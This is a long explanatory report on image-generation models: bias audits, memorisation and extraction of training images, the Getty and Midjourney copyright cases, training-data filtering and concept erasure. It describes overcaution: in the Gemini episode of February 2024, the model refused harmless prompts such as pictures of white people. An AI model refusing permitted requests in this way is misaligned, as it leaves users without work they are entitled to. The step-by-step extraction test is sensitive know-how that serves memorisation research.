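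Balestri's audit has the clearest evidence that wording matters. It used four apparently interchangeable prompts, each followed by "photorealistic", and generated 400 images per prompt with each of two commercial models in January 2026. DeepFace again did the classifying:

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
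| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The margin of error is 5 points or less, so chance can't explain the differences. Changing "a person" to "someone" turned a male majority into a female one in OpenAI's model, which users couldn't predict from the meaning of the words. The two models also have opposite defaults, so knowing one model's default doesn't help a user predict the other's.

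The two systems were more alike on race. The program classified 96.9% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's images and 95.9% of those in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's as white. It found no Black people in 1,600 Gemini images, which puts the upper limit on their share for that set of prompts at about 0.2%, if the program's labels are right. Balestri treated both systems as black boxes, so the audit can't show whether the defaults come from the training data, the tuning or changes to the prompts.

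### The Gemini episode of February 2024

A provider can change a default by tuning the model or by adding details to the prompt. In July 2022, for example, OpenAI introduced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people more varied when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. The best-known failure of this approach came from Google.

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, the app's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and its apparent refusal to draw white people were causing outrage, Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google disabled the generation of people on February 22, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

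A Google senior vice president explained what had happened the next day (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said that Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but said he couldn't guarantee that it would produce no more embarrassing results.

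Raghavan didn't say whether the variety came from changes to the model or from text added to prompts. In either case, Gemini behaved as if it had a standing instruction to vary the people it depicted. Such an instruction works for "a football player", where ethnicity really is open. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention ethnicity either, but the historical context largely determines it. A system that adds "South Asian" or "Black" whenever a prompt doesn't specify ethnicity will treat both prompts the same way, so it needs to recognise which details the context has already fixed.

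Some critics blamed the failure on a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant attempt that went wrong, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* said the pictures often played down or left out white people.

Supporters of adjusting defaults argue that an unadjusted model isn't neutral, because its defaults reflect who appears in web pictures and how people caption them. Even choices made for other reasons, such as filtering out sexual images, can change how often the model depicts men and women. Opponents argue that a company shouldn't secretly rewrite requests to suit its own values, and that users can ask for variety if they want it.

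Both sides can agree that a model should follow explicit descriptions and historical facts, but they disagree about which standard it should use when a prompt leaves the choice open. For the prompt "a scientist", a provider could aim for equal numbers of men and women, the proportions in a particular country's workforce, or whatever the training data produces. In the United States, the first two standards give nearly the same result for scientists but very different results for nurses, 87% of whom are women. Audits can measure how far a model is from each standard but can't determine which one to use.

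Leaving the choice to users gives uneven results. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added requests for diversity to prompts about five occupations and tested them on five models. Some models produced a more varied group of people, some hardly changed, and others overcorrected until their pictures were uniform in a different way.

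## Testing whether the model reproduces its training images

A model's defaults usually reflect thousands of training pictures at once, but occasionally a prompt makes the model reproduce one particular picture almost exactly. This is called memorisation. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, when given the name of the American author Ann Graham Lotz, produced a nearly identical copy of the portrait on her Wikipedia page. Memorisation can infringe copyright and expose private pictures. LAION's data, for example, includes medical images of patients that nobody meant to publish.

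### What counts as a copy

Nasr and colleagues compared pictures pixel by pixel:

d(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / n )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values at the same place in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of values. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. The copy of the Lotz portrait was 0.031 from the original. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on average. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers counted a distance of up to 0.15 as a match.

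A generated harbour scene with thick, swirling brushstrokes imitates Van Gogh's style without copying any of his paintings. *The Starry Night* is a harder case, because many photographs, posters and mugs on the web show it with different crops and colours. A generated version might have the same cypress, moon and village, each slightly out of place. Most people would call that a copy of the painting, but its pixels could be far from those of every training image.

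Drawing a well-known person or character doesn't require memorisation either. Stable Diffusion's "photograph of Barack Obama" was easy to recognise, yet even the closest training images were at a distance of more than 0.3. Darth Vader is harder to judge because he looks almost the same in every picture, so any accurate front view against a black background will resemble some training image. A matching detail that isn't fixed by the character's design, such as a particular reflection on the helmet, would be better evidence of memorisation.

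Pictures can also match by chance. Nasr and colleagues trained small models on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs, and looked for generated images within a distance of 0.05 of a training image. Nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore divided each generated image's distance to the nearest training image by half its average distance to the 50 nearest training images. If a generated sky is 0.06 from its nearest match and about 0.06 from the other 49, the result is 2. If a generated car is 0.07 from one training picture and about 0.2 from the other 49, the result is roughly 0.7. The car's lower result is much stronger evidence of copying, even though its raw distance is larger.

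The pixel measure can miss partial copies. Suppose a shop photographs the same phone case with hundreds of designs, and a model reproduces everything except the design, which covers 40% of the picture. If the pixel values in that area are off by 0.5, the distance is √(0.4 × 0.25), or 0.32, and the copy isn't counted as a match. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls these copies "template verbatims". To find them, a tester has to retrieve the likely source and mask the part that varies.

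### How researchers extracted images from Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues ran their main experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the 160 million images in its training set. They expected the model to be most likely to reproduce duplicated images, so they compared CLIP embeddings to find near-copies and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images. They generated 500 images for each caption, 175 million in total.

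A program then searched for captions that produced almost the same picture whatever the seed. It divided each image into 16 tiles and measured the difference between two images as the largest distance between tiles in the same position, so that pictures with the same grey background but different subjects would not count as alike. If at least 10 of a caption's 500 images all matched each other, the program flagged them as likely copies, and the researchers compared them with the training set.

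The researchers found 94 training images that the model had reproduced to within 0.15 on the pixel measure, and another 13 by inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye. (The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 make 107.) Either total is about 3 in 10,000 of the captions tried. The researchers chose captions that seemed likely to produce copies, so a random prompt should produce one far less often. But the model may have memorised more images than the search found, because the researchers tried only a small share of the captions and the pixel measure misses partial copies.

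Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. About a third came with an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

The researchers also tested Imagen, Google's larger model, on its 1,000 most duplicated captions and extracted 23 images. They concluded that Imagen memorised at a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion. This comparison is unfair to Imagen, because the 1,000 most duplicated captions should yield copies at a higher rate than the 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion. A better comparison uses unusual pictures, which the researchers identified by how far their CLIP embeddings were from any others. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual training images, none of which had duplicates in the training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual.

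### Duplicates and captions

Most of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in its training set. One hundred copies make up less than one in a million of the training images, so a picture can be reproduced without being common. But this experiment can't show how many copies it takes for the model to reproduce an image, because the researchers deliberately searched among duplicated images.

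The researchers tested the effect of deduplication on CIFAR-10. Their models reproduced 1,280 training images in about a million attempts. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, the number fell 23% to 986. They expected a larger effect on models like Stable Diffusion, where copying was more closely linked to duplication, but they didn't retrain one to test this.

Some images seem easier to memorise than others, largely regardless of the type of model. A GAN, an older kind of image generator, memorised 361 of the CIFAR-10 images. Of these, 244 were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had memorised, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

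Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* that captions contributed about as much to copying as duplicated images did. Copying was common in models that generated from captions, but often didn't occur in models trained without text. This is probably because a caption can identify a single picture. Few training images would have the name "Ann Graham Lotz" in their captions, so the model can lower its loss by linking the name to one portrait of her. Somepalli and colleagues reduced copying by randomly varying the captions during training and generation.

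This suggests that recaptioning should reduce copying if each picture gets several different descriptions, as in MONET. It could also increase it, because a 100-word description fits one picture more precisely than "tea set" does. Developers who keep names from the web text also keep the most obvious labels. Nobody seems to have measured the overall effect of recaptioning on copying in a large model.

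The text encoder may also affect memorization. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces memorization to the CLIP embeddings used in early versions of Stable Diffusion. If that is right, results from those versions may not apply to newer models that encode prompts with a language model.

### What is known about newer models

Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney version 4, and found that template verbatims still appeared in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Images built on the same template may differ enough for a duplicate search to miss them, while their shared parts are repeated often enough for the model to learn them.

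Most published extraction counts are for models released in 2022 and 2023. There seem to be no comparable figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5, Nano Banana Pro or Midjourney version 8. Much of the 2026 research is about reducing memorisation. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reviews methods used during the original training or later fine-tuning, and proposes a method that steers the model away from the memorised picture during generation. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes strengthening the influence of the text.

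Larger datasets should reduce copying if the model trains on each picture fewer times, but newer models also tend to have more parameters. Nasr and colleagues attributed Imagen's extra copying to its greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset, without separating these causes. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, better models also leaked more information about their training data. So it is unclear whether current models copy more or less than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

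### A test for someone with the training data

A developer, or an outside expert with access to the data and the model, could adapt the 2023 method as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every training image and group the near-copies.
2. Choose captions from the most duplicated images, the most unusual images and a random sample of the rest.
3. Generate 500 images for each caption with different seeds and the settings that users get.
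4. Flag any caption for which at least 10 images are nearly identical.
5. Search the training set for the closest match to each flagged image, allowing for crops. Compare its distance with those of the 50 nearest training images to rule out blue skies.
6. Mask the parts that vary and compare again, to find template copies.
7. Have people judge the remaining candidates without telling them which images the program considers copies.
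8. Repeat the test with captions of similar pictures that the model never saw, to estimate how many matches occur by chance.

Only the random sample in step 2 can show how often copying happens overall. Even if 3,000 random captions produce no copies, as many as a million captions in a training set of a billion images could still produce them. Step 4 can miss a picture that the model reproduces only once or twice in 500 attempts, so a thorough tester would also search for matches to some of the unflagged images.

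Developers can set up a test that takes less compute by adding "canaries", artificial images that exist nowhere else, to the training data. After training, they compare the model's loss on the canaries with its loss on similar images left out of training. Nasr and colleagues used pictures of random noise, and some reached the highest score on this test after appearing in the training data only twice. A low loss shows that the model has learned something about an image, but doesn't prove that anyone can recover the image from the model.

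### What outsiders can conclude

A person without access to the training data can still find individual copies. Midjourney keeps its training data private, yet Webster extracted images from version 4. If a model's output matches a photograph that was online before training began, down to the creases in a shirt, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The test for repeated images is less reliable on its own. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues could set the threshold to identify 50 copies with no false alarms. But Liu and colleagues found that preference tuning can make a model produce nearly the same picture from every seed without copying anything. Prompt rewriting can also hide copying, because a memorised picture may not appear if a chat model adds new details to each request, even when the original caption would have produced it.

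Failing to find copies in a hosted system's output is weak evidence that the model doesn't reproduce its training images, because the tester doesn't know the training captions and the provider may have blocked the prompts that produce copies. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods depended on aids such as known captions, access to the training set or very large numbers of generated images.

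Someone who has an open-weight model but not its training data can use membership inference, which estimates whether a given picture was in the training set. The simplest version measures how well the model removes noise from the picture, because models usually do this better on images they were trained on. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger version to identify 71% of the training images of a CIFAR-10 model while wrongly flagging 1% of other images. That error rate is too high for searching the web for training images. If 1 in 1,000 candidate pictures was in the training set, only about 7% of the flagged pictures would be training images. The stronger version also required training 16 more models on similar data, which would be extremely expensive for a large generator.

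### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a company that licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London. Getty originally claimed that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion and that the model's output infringed its copyright. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), handed down on November 4, did not decide these two claims because Getty had dropped them shortly before closing submissions. There was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples of infringing images.

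Getty's main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the United Kingdom. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy under British law because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have been unlawful if done in the United Kingdom. It didn't claim that the model contained copies of the photographs. Stability replied that the law covers only physical articles and that the model contains learned parameters, not copies of pictures.

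Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, but dismissed the claim because an infringing copy must be a copy, and she found that the model was not one. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes her finding that the model's weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

An expert told the court that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights of the early Stable Diffusion models only 3.44 gigabytes, according to TechnoLlama's legal blog post *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The weights therefore have room for about 21 bytes for each of the 160 million images that Nasr and colleagues counted. That is too little to hold copies of them all, but the model could still hold copies of a few. For example, 100 pictures compressed to 50 kilobytes each would take up 5 megabytes, about 0.15% of the file.

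The judge accepted that models can memorise pictures but found no evidence that this one had memorised any of Getty's. Her finding is compatible with the extraction experiments, which found copies of about 100 images out of 160 million. TechnoLlama agrees with the ruling and argues that copyright law gives owners control over reproduction, not memorisation, so the relevant question is whether the model can output the owner's picture. In GEMA v OpenAI, a case about song lyrics, a Munich court took a different view of whether a model stores works. Farmaki, writing for City Law Forum, suggests the London ruling may not extend to models that behave differently from Stable Diffusion.

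Getty won a small part of its trademark case because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added a recognisable Getty or iStock watermark to new pictures. Such a watermark is an extreme example of a repeated template. It appears on millions of different photographs, so a model can learn to reproduce it without memorising any of them.

On December 16, 2025, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the same judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had considered for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks. She also recorded in the order that Getty had abandoned its claims about training and output, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address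 all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty is also suing Stability in California, where the abandoned question about training could be decided because Getty alleges that the training took place in the United States. That case was still at the pre-trial stage when the law firm Mills & Reeve described it.

### Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios complain that Midjourney can generate characters they own, such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. American copyright law can protect a distinctive character as well as a particular picture, so the studios may not need to show that Midjourney produces near-exact copies of any film frame.

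Midjourney argues that training on pictures of copyrighted characters is fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Midjourney* that the company also wants to show that the studios train their own models on unlicensed material, even if only for storyboards. Midjourney says this would prove that the practice is customary in the industry. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called the request for their internal documents a fishing expedition. He said the studios don't want to stop AI or close Midjourney's business, only to stop the company copying their films and programmes.

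In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covered only uses that led to pictures and videos for consumers. In July, Midjourney asked the court to remove that limit.

In July, Midjourney also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement. It relies on Cox, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the request by mid-October.

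The studios suing Midjourney will be able to examine its training data. On September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a procedure that both sides had agreed on, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 and its video model, including captions, metadata and any embeddings it has kept, into cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person under oath.

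With this material, the experts can search for film stills, count their near-copies and use the original captions as prompts. Finding a still in the data would show that Midjourney copied it for training, which supports the studios' case only if the court rejects the fair use defence. If the model reliably reproduces the still from its caption, that would also show memorisation. The order covers the data but not the models, so the experts may have to test the captions through Midjourney's ordinary service, which may now block prompts that worked on an older version.

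## Removing unwanted content from the training data or the model

To stop a model from producing certain images, developers can filter pictures out of the training data or change the model's parameters, or weights, after training but before release, a method known as concept erasure. If the filter misses something, developers have to train the model again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours.

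### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL-E 2

OpenAI removed graphic violence and sexual content from the hundreds of millions of image-text pairs used to train DALL-E 2. To find these images, staff wrote a definition for each category, collected a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a classifier on them, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*.

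The team then improved the classifiers by choosing which other images people should label. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that a classifier had flagged at a very cautious setting. Most of these were harmless, so the labellers also saw less disturbing material. To find the images that a classifier missed, the team trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which violating images they often misclassified. A program searched the unlabelled images for similar ones, and people labelled those too.

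The final filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI accepted losing these images because a developer can always add data later, while removing something a model has already learned is much harder.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, DALL-E 2's predecessor, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less violent and sexual content when prompted for it. For the prompt "a ceo", it also drew almost only men, while the unfiltered version drew a smaller majority of men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that web pictures may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

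The remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats then make up two-thirds of the remaining images. Doubling the loss for each dog image restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including the image twice.

OpenAI calculated the weights automatically. Another classifier looked at equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and estimated which dataset each image x came from. The weight was

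w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The classifier had to be simple enough to detect only broad categories. If it had learned the filter's exact rule, it would have given every remaining image the same weight, and the weighting would have had no effect.

With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values, and a GLIDE model tuned with them behaved much more like the unfiltered one. The method corrects only the imbalance that filtering adds, so a model that already drew mostly male chief executives will continue to do so. It also cannot restore the variety of the removed pictures. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI made its filters less selective, which increased the training data and reduced the bias against generating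 women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

A filter can work well on average and still miss a small amount of extremely harmful material. In December 2023, Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the search covered more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

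The researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with lists of known abuse images that child-protection organisations maintain, so they didn't have to view the material. The confirmed cases make up about one in 5.8 million of LAION-5B's pairs, far too few for a random sample to reveal.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, the day before the report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months. On August 30, 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.53 billion pairs. To find the links to remove, LAION compared its stored fingerprints with Stanford's and with about 16 million from British and Canadian child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). It found and removed 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. LAION believes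 that more than half of the 2,236 links no longer worked.

The Stanford researchers called their count "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), while LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound. That bound covers only images that LAION's partners already knew about in July 2024. LAION also used a kind of fingerprint that matches only identical files, so it would miss a resized copy. The number of unknown images could be larger, and it can't be determined from either count.

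LAION's own detector for sexual images gave almost all the matches scores above 0.95, so a strict cut-off would have excluded most of the known abuse images. LAION still concluded that automatic filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommends that anyone building a web dataset also use the child-protection organisations' lists.

The main version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million images that score above 0.95 and also have suspicious words in their text. A stricter version leaves out all images that score above 0.45, about 176 million. When Aubin and colleagues built MONET, they kept only the LAION images that were also in the English part of the stricter version, which removed 1.29 million. Their own three detectors then flagged another 1.19 million images in the combined pool. They also inspected the images most similar to a few known unsafe ones and found nothing more, but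 they warn that no filtering process is guaranteed to catch everything.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and its users

Stability AI filtered much more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. It used the same LAION detector with a threshold of 0.1, according to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*. The filter could therefore remove a picture that the detector rated 85% likely to be harmless. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the purpose was to prevent child abuse images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as writing, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." NSFW, or "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content here.

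Many users objected to the filter. Some called it censorship and said the company was taking decisions away from the people who used its model. "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" one asked, according to Artnet News. Users also complained that the model no longer imitated particular artists, but the filter wasn't responsible for that. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque attributed it to a change in how the model encoded text.

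Users had a stronger case about pictures of people. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for the model to draw people well. The company loosened the filter and trained the model further for version 2.1, which it released about two weeks after version 2.0.

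The strict filter reduced nudity but didn't eliminate it. Gandikota and colleagues gave 4,703 prompts from a test for inappropriate images to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The models also had different text encoders and training, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

A fall from 17% to 9% is a clear improvement for someone who doesn't want nudity, but it matters less for someone who does and can keep generating images. If each image were an independent attempt at these rates, the chance of getting nudity at least once in ten images would fall from 84% to 61%.

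### Why filtering may not be enough

Suppose a developer deletes every picture of a blue teapot from the training data so that the model can't draw one. The model can still learn what blue looks like from blue cups and what teapots look like from red teapots, then combine the two. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete every picture of a teapot or of anything blue, and lose many harmless pictures. Even then, a user could show the model a blue teapot in a reference picture, or fine-tune it on a few photographs with a method such as DreamBooth.

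The same argument applies to images of child sexual abuse. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reports that, before Stanford's discovery, researchers thought image models produced such images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. The discovery showed that some models had probably trained on real abuse images too, but a model trained without those images could still combine the other two kinds. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow such recommendations.

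Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They trained image models from scratch on two public datasets, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, with and without pictures of children. They measured how easily each model could produce an image of a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in that kept the experiment legal and ethical.

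Pictures of children were difficult to remove. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic detectors. In a sample of pictures of people, the best one found 94% of the pictures of children but also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a dataset of billions, missing 6% of the pictures of children would leave millions behind. The researchers estimated that about 519,000 pictures of children remained in the larger of the two datasets.

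*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but by at most about ten extra attempts. The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked at least six years older. Further training could restore the missing concept, even in a model whose training data had contained no children. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

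The filter also changed harmless pictures, because deleting one kind of picture also deletes the other things that usually appear in it. The filtered models had trouble with playgrounds, and for the prompt "mother" they drew older women without babies. OpenAI had found the same kind of side effect with "a ceo".

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) used painting styles to test whether a user can supply what a filter removed. They trained a model on 9.1 million photographs after removing as much art as they could. In a sample of 10,000 images, about 70 still showed some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but none showed paintings. The text encoder had been trained only on text, so it had not learned from images of paintings either.

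Researchers started with a model trained without paintings and trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist. In 76.2% of the style comparisons in a survey, people preferred the results to pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made from the artist's name. So a model can learn a painter's style from a few examples even if its earlier training included no paintings.

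The photograph-only model did much worse when it was given a style without further training. StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture, scored 0.47 for similarity to the artist's work with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22 with the photograph-only model. People also preferred StyleAligned with Stable Diffusion to the trained add-on more than two-thirds of the time. Leaving paintings out of the training data therefore still lowered the quality of the results, especially those made from reference pictures.

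A reference picture works better when it supplies something very specific, such as a face. O'Brien and Hadero describe people using image tools to turn ordinary social-media photographs of teenagers into fake nudes. Filtering those teenagers out of the training data could not have prevented this, because the users provided the photographs.

Filtering can work very well if it removes a broad concept entirely. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier version of GLIDE whose developers removed all pictures of people from its training data. They couldn't get it to draw a person with any prompt they tried. But few users would want a general image model that can't draw people.

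Filtering also works when the unwanted output depends on particular pictures. OpenAI found that models it built before DALL-E 2 reproduced a few hundred training images in a test with 50,000 prompts. After it removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, a retrained model reproduced none. This implies, at 95% confidence, a reproduction rate below about 6 in 100,000 for similar prompts. People slightly preferred the new model's pictures, so the filtering had no obvious drawback.

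The recombination argument is therefore right that filtering rarely makes an output impossible, unless developers are willing to give up much more than that output. But imperfect filtering can still be useful. Stable Diffusion 2 produced nudity about half as often, the child-filtered models needed more attempts and drew older-looking children, and the photograph-only model was worse at copying a reference style. Filtering protects ordinary users from unwanted images much better than it stops someone willing to retrain a model for an afternoon.

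### Erased Stable Diffusion

Concept erasure tries to correct a model that has already learned something unwanted. Gandikota and colleagues published one of the first methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023. It needs only the concept's name, not training pictures.

The goal is to make images less likely the more strongly they suggest the concept. If P(x) is the original probability of an image x, and P(k | x) is the probability that the image shows concept k, the new distribution should satisfy

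P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(k | x)^η

The number η sets the strength of the removal. Suppose η is 1, and two pictures were equally likely before the removal. If the first has a 90% chance of being in Van Gogh's style and the second has a 1% chance, the second becomes 90 times as likely as the first.

ESD achieves this by training the model to do permanently what a negative prompt does for one image. At each training step, the model being edited produces a partly finished picture from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original then makes two noise predictions for that picture, one with the name (c) and one with no text (u). The training target is

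target = u − η (c − u)

and the loss is the squared difference between this target and the edited model's prediction with the name. If u is 0.20, c is 0.30 and η is 1, the target is 0.10. The original model would move towards the concept, and the edited one learns to move the same distance away.

Guidance then strengthens the effect. If the weight is 7.5 and the prediction without text stays the same, the edited model's result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.10) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 for the original model. The method needs only 1,000 training steps with one picture each, a tiny fraction of the work of training a new model.

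The effect depends on which layers the training changes. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, which feed the prompt into the image network. It removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and has little effect on other artists. The other, ESD-u, changes all the other layers of the network. These help form objects and styles even when the prompt doesn't mention them, so ESD-u removes the concept more broadly. It also removed some of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

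"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" reports that its method, ESD, was about as effective at removing nudity as retraining on filtered data. To test the removal of artists' styles, participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated a sixth image's similarity to them from 1 to 5. They rated ESD's images as less similar to the artist's work than images made with negative prompts or a related technique. This comparison covered only four artists and one animated series.

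### Erasing by solving an equation

Some newer methods calculate the new weights directly, without training the model step by step. They change the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn a word's embedding into the keys and values described earlier. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) gives the objective of one such method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE):

minimise Σ ‖W e − W_old g‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖²

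Here W_old is the original matrix and W is the new one. The first sum covers the concepts to erase. For each concept, such as "Van Gogh", it makes W produce from the embedding e what W_old produced from the embedding g of a replacement, such as "painting". The second sum covers the concepts p that the developer wants to keep, and makes W produce the same output for them as W_old did. The best W has an exact formula, so a computer can find it quickly.

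*Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on this idea with a method called SPACE. Its formula has one term that maps each erased concept to a guide concept and a similar term for the concepts to keep. A third term helps preserve other concepts and ensures that the formula has a solution. SPACE applies the formula repeatedly to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero.

A small made-up example shows why related concepts are hard to protect. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with (1, 1) for "Van Gogh", (1, 0.8) for "Cézanne" and (1, 0) for "painting", and the old matrix is the single row (2, 3). The developer wants to replace "Van Gogh" with "painting" and keep the other two unchanged. The weights that minimise UCE's objective are about (2.29, 0.86):

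| Embedding | Old output | Wanted output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Cézanne | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| painting | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The edit only partly removes Van Gogh and damages Cézanne, because the two embeddings are so similar that the matrix can't map them to very different outputs. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves much more room to separate concepts. But a developer may want to protect thousands of concepts, and must either list them or rely on a general penalty.

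Researchers are also developing erasure methods for newer generators. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in flow-matching models as reward optimisation, similar to the reinforcement learning that developers use to help models draw the right number of objects.

### Damage to related concepts

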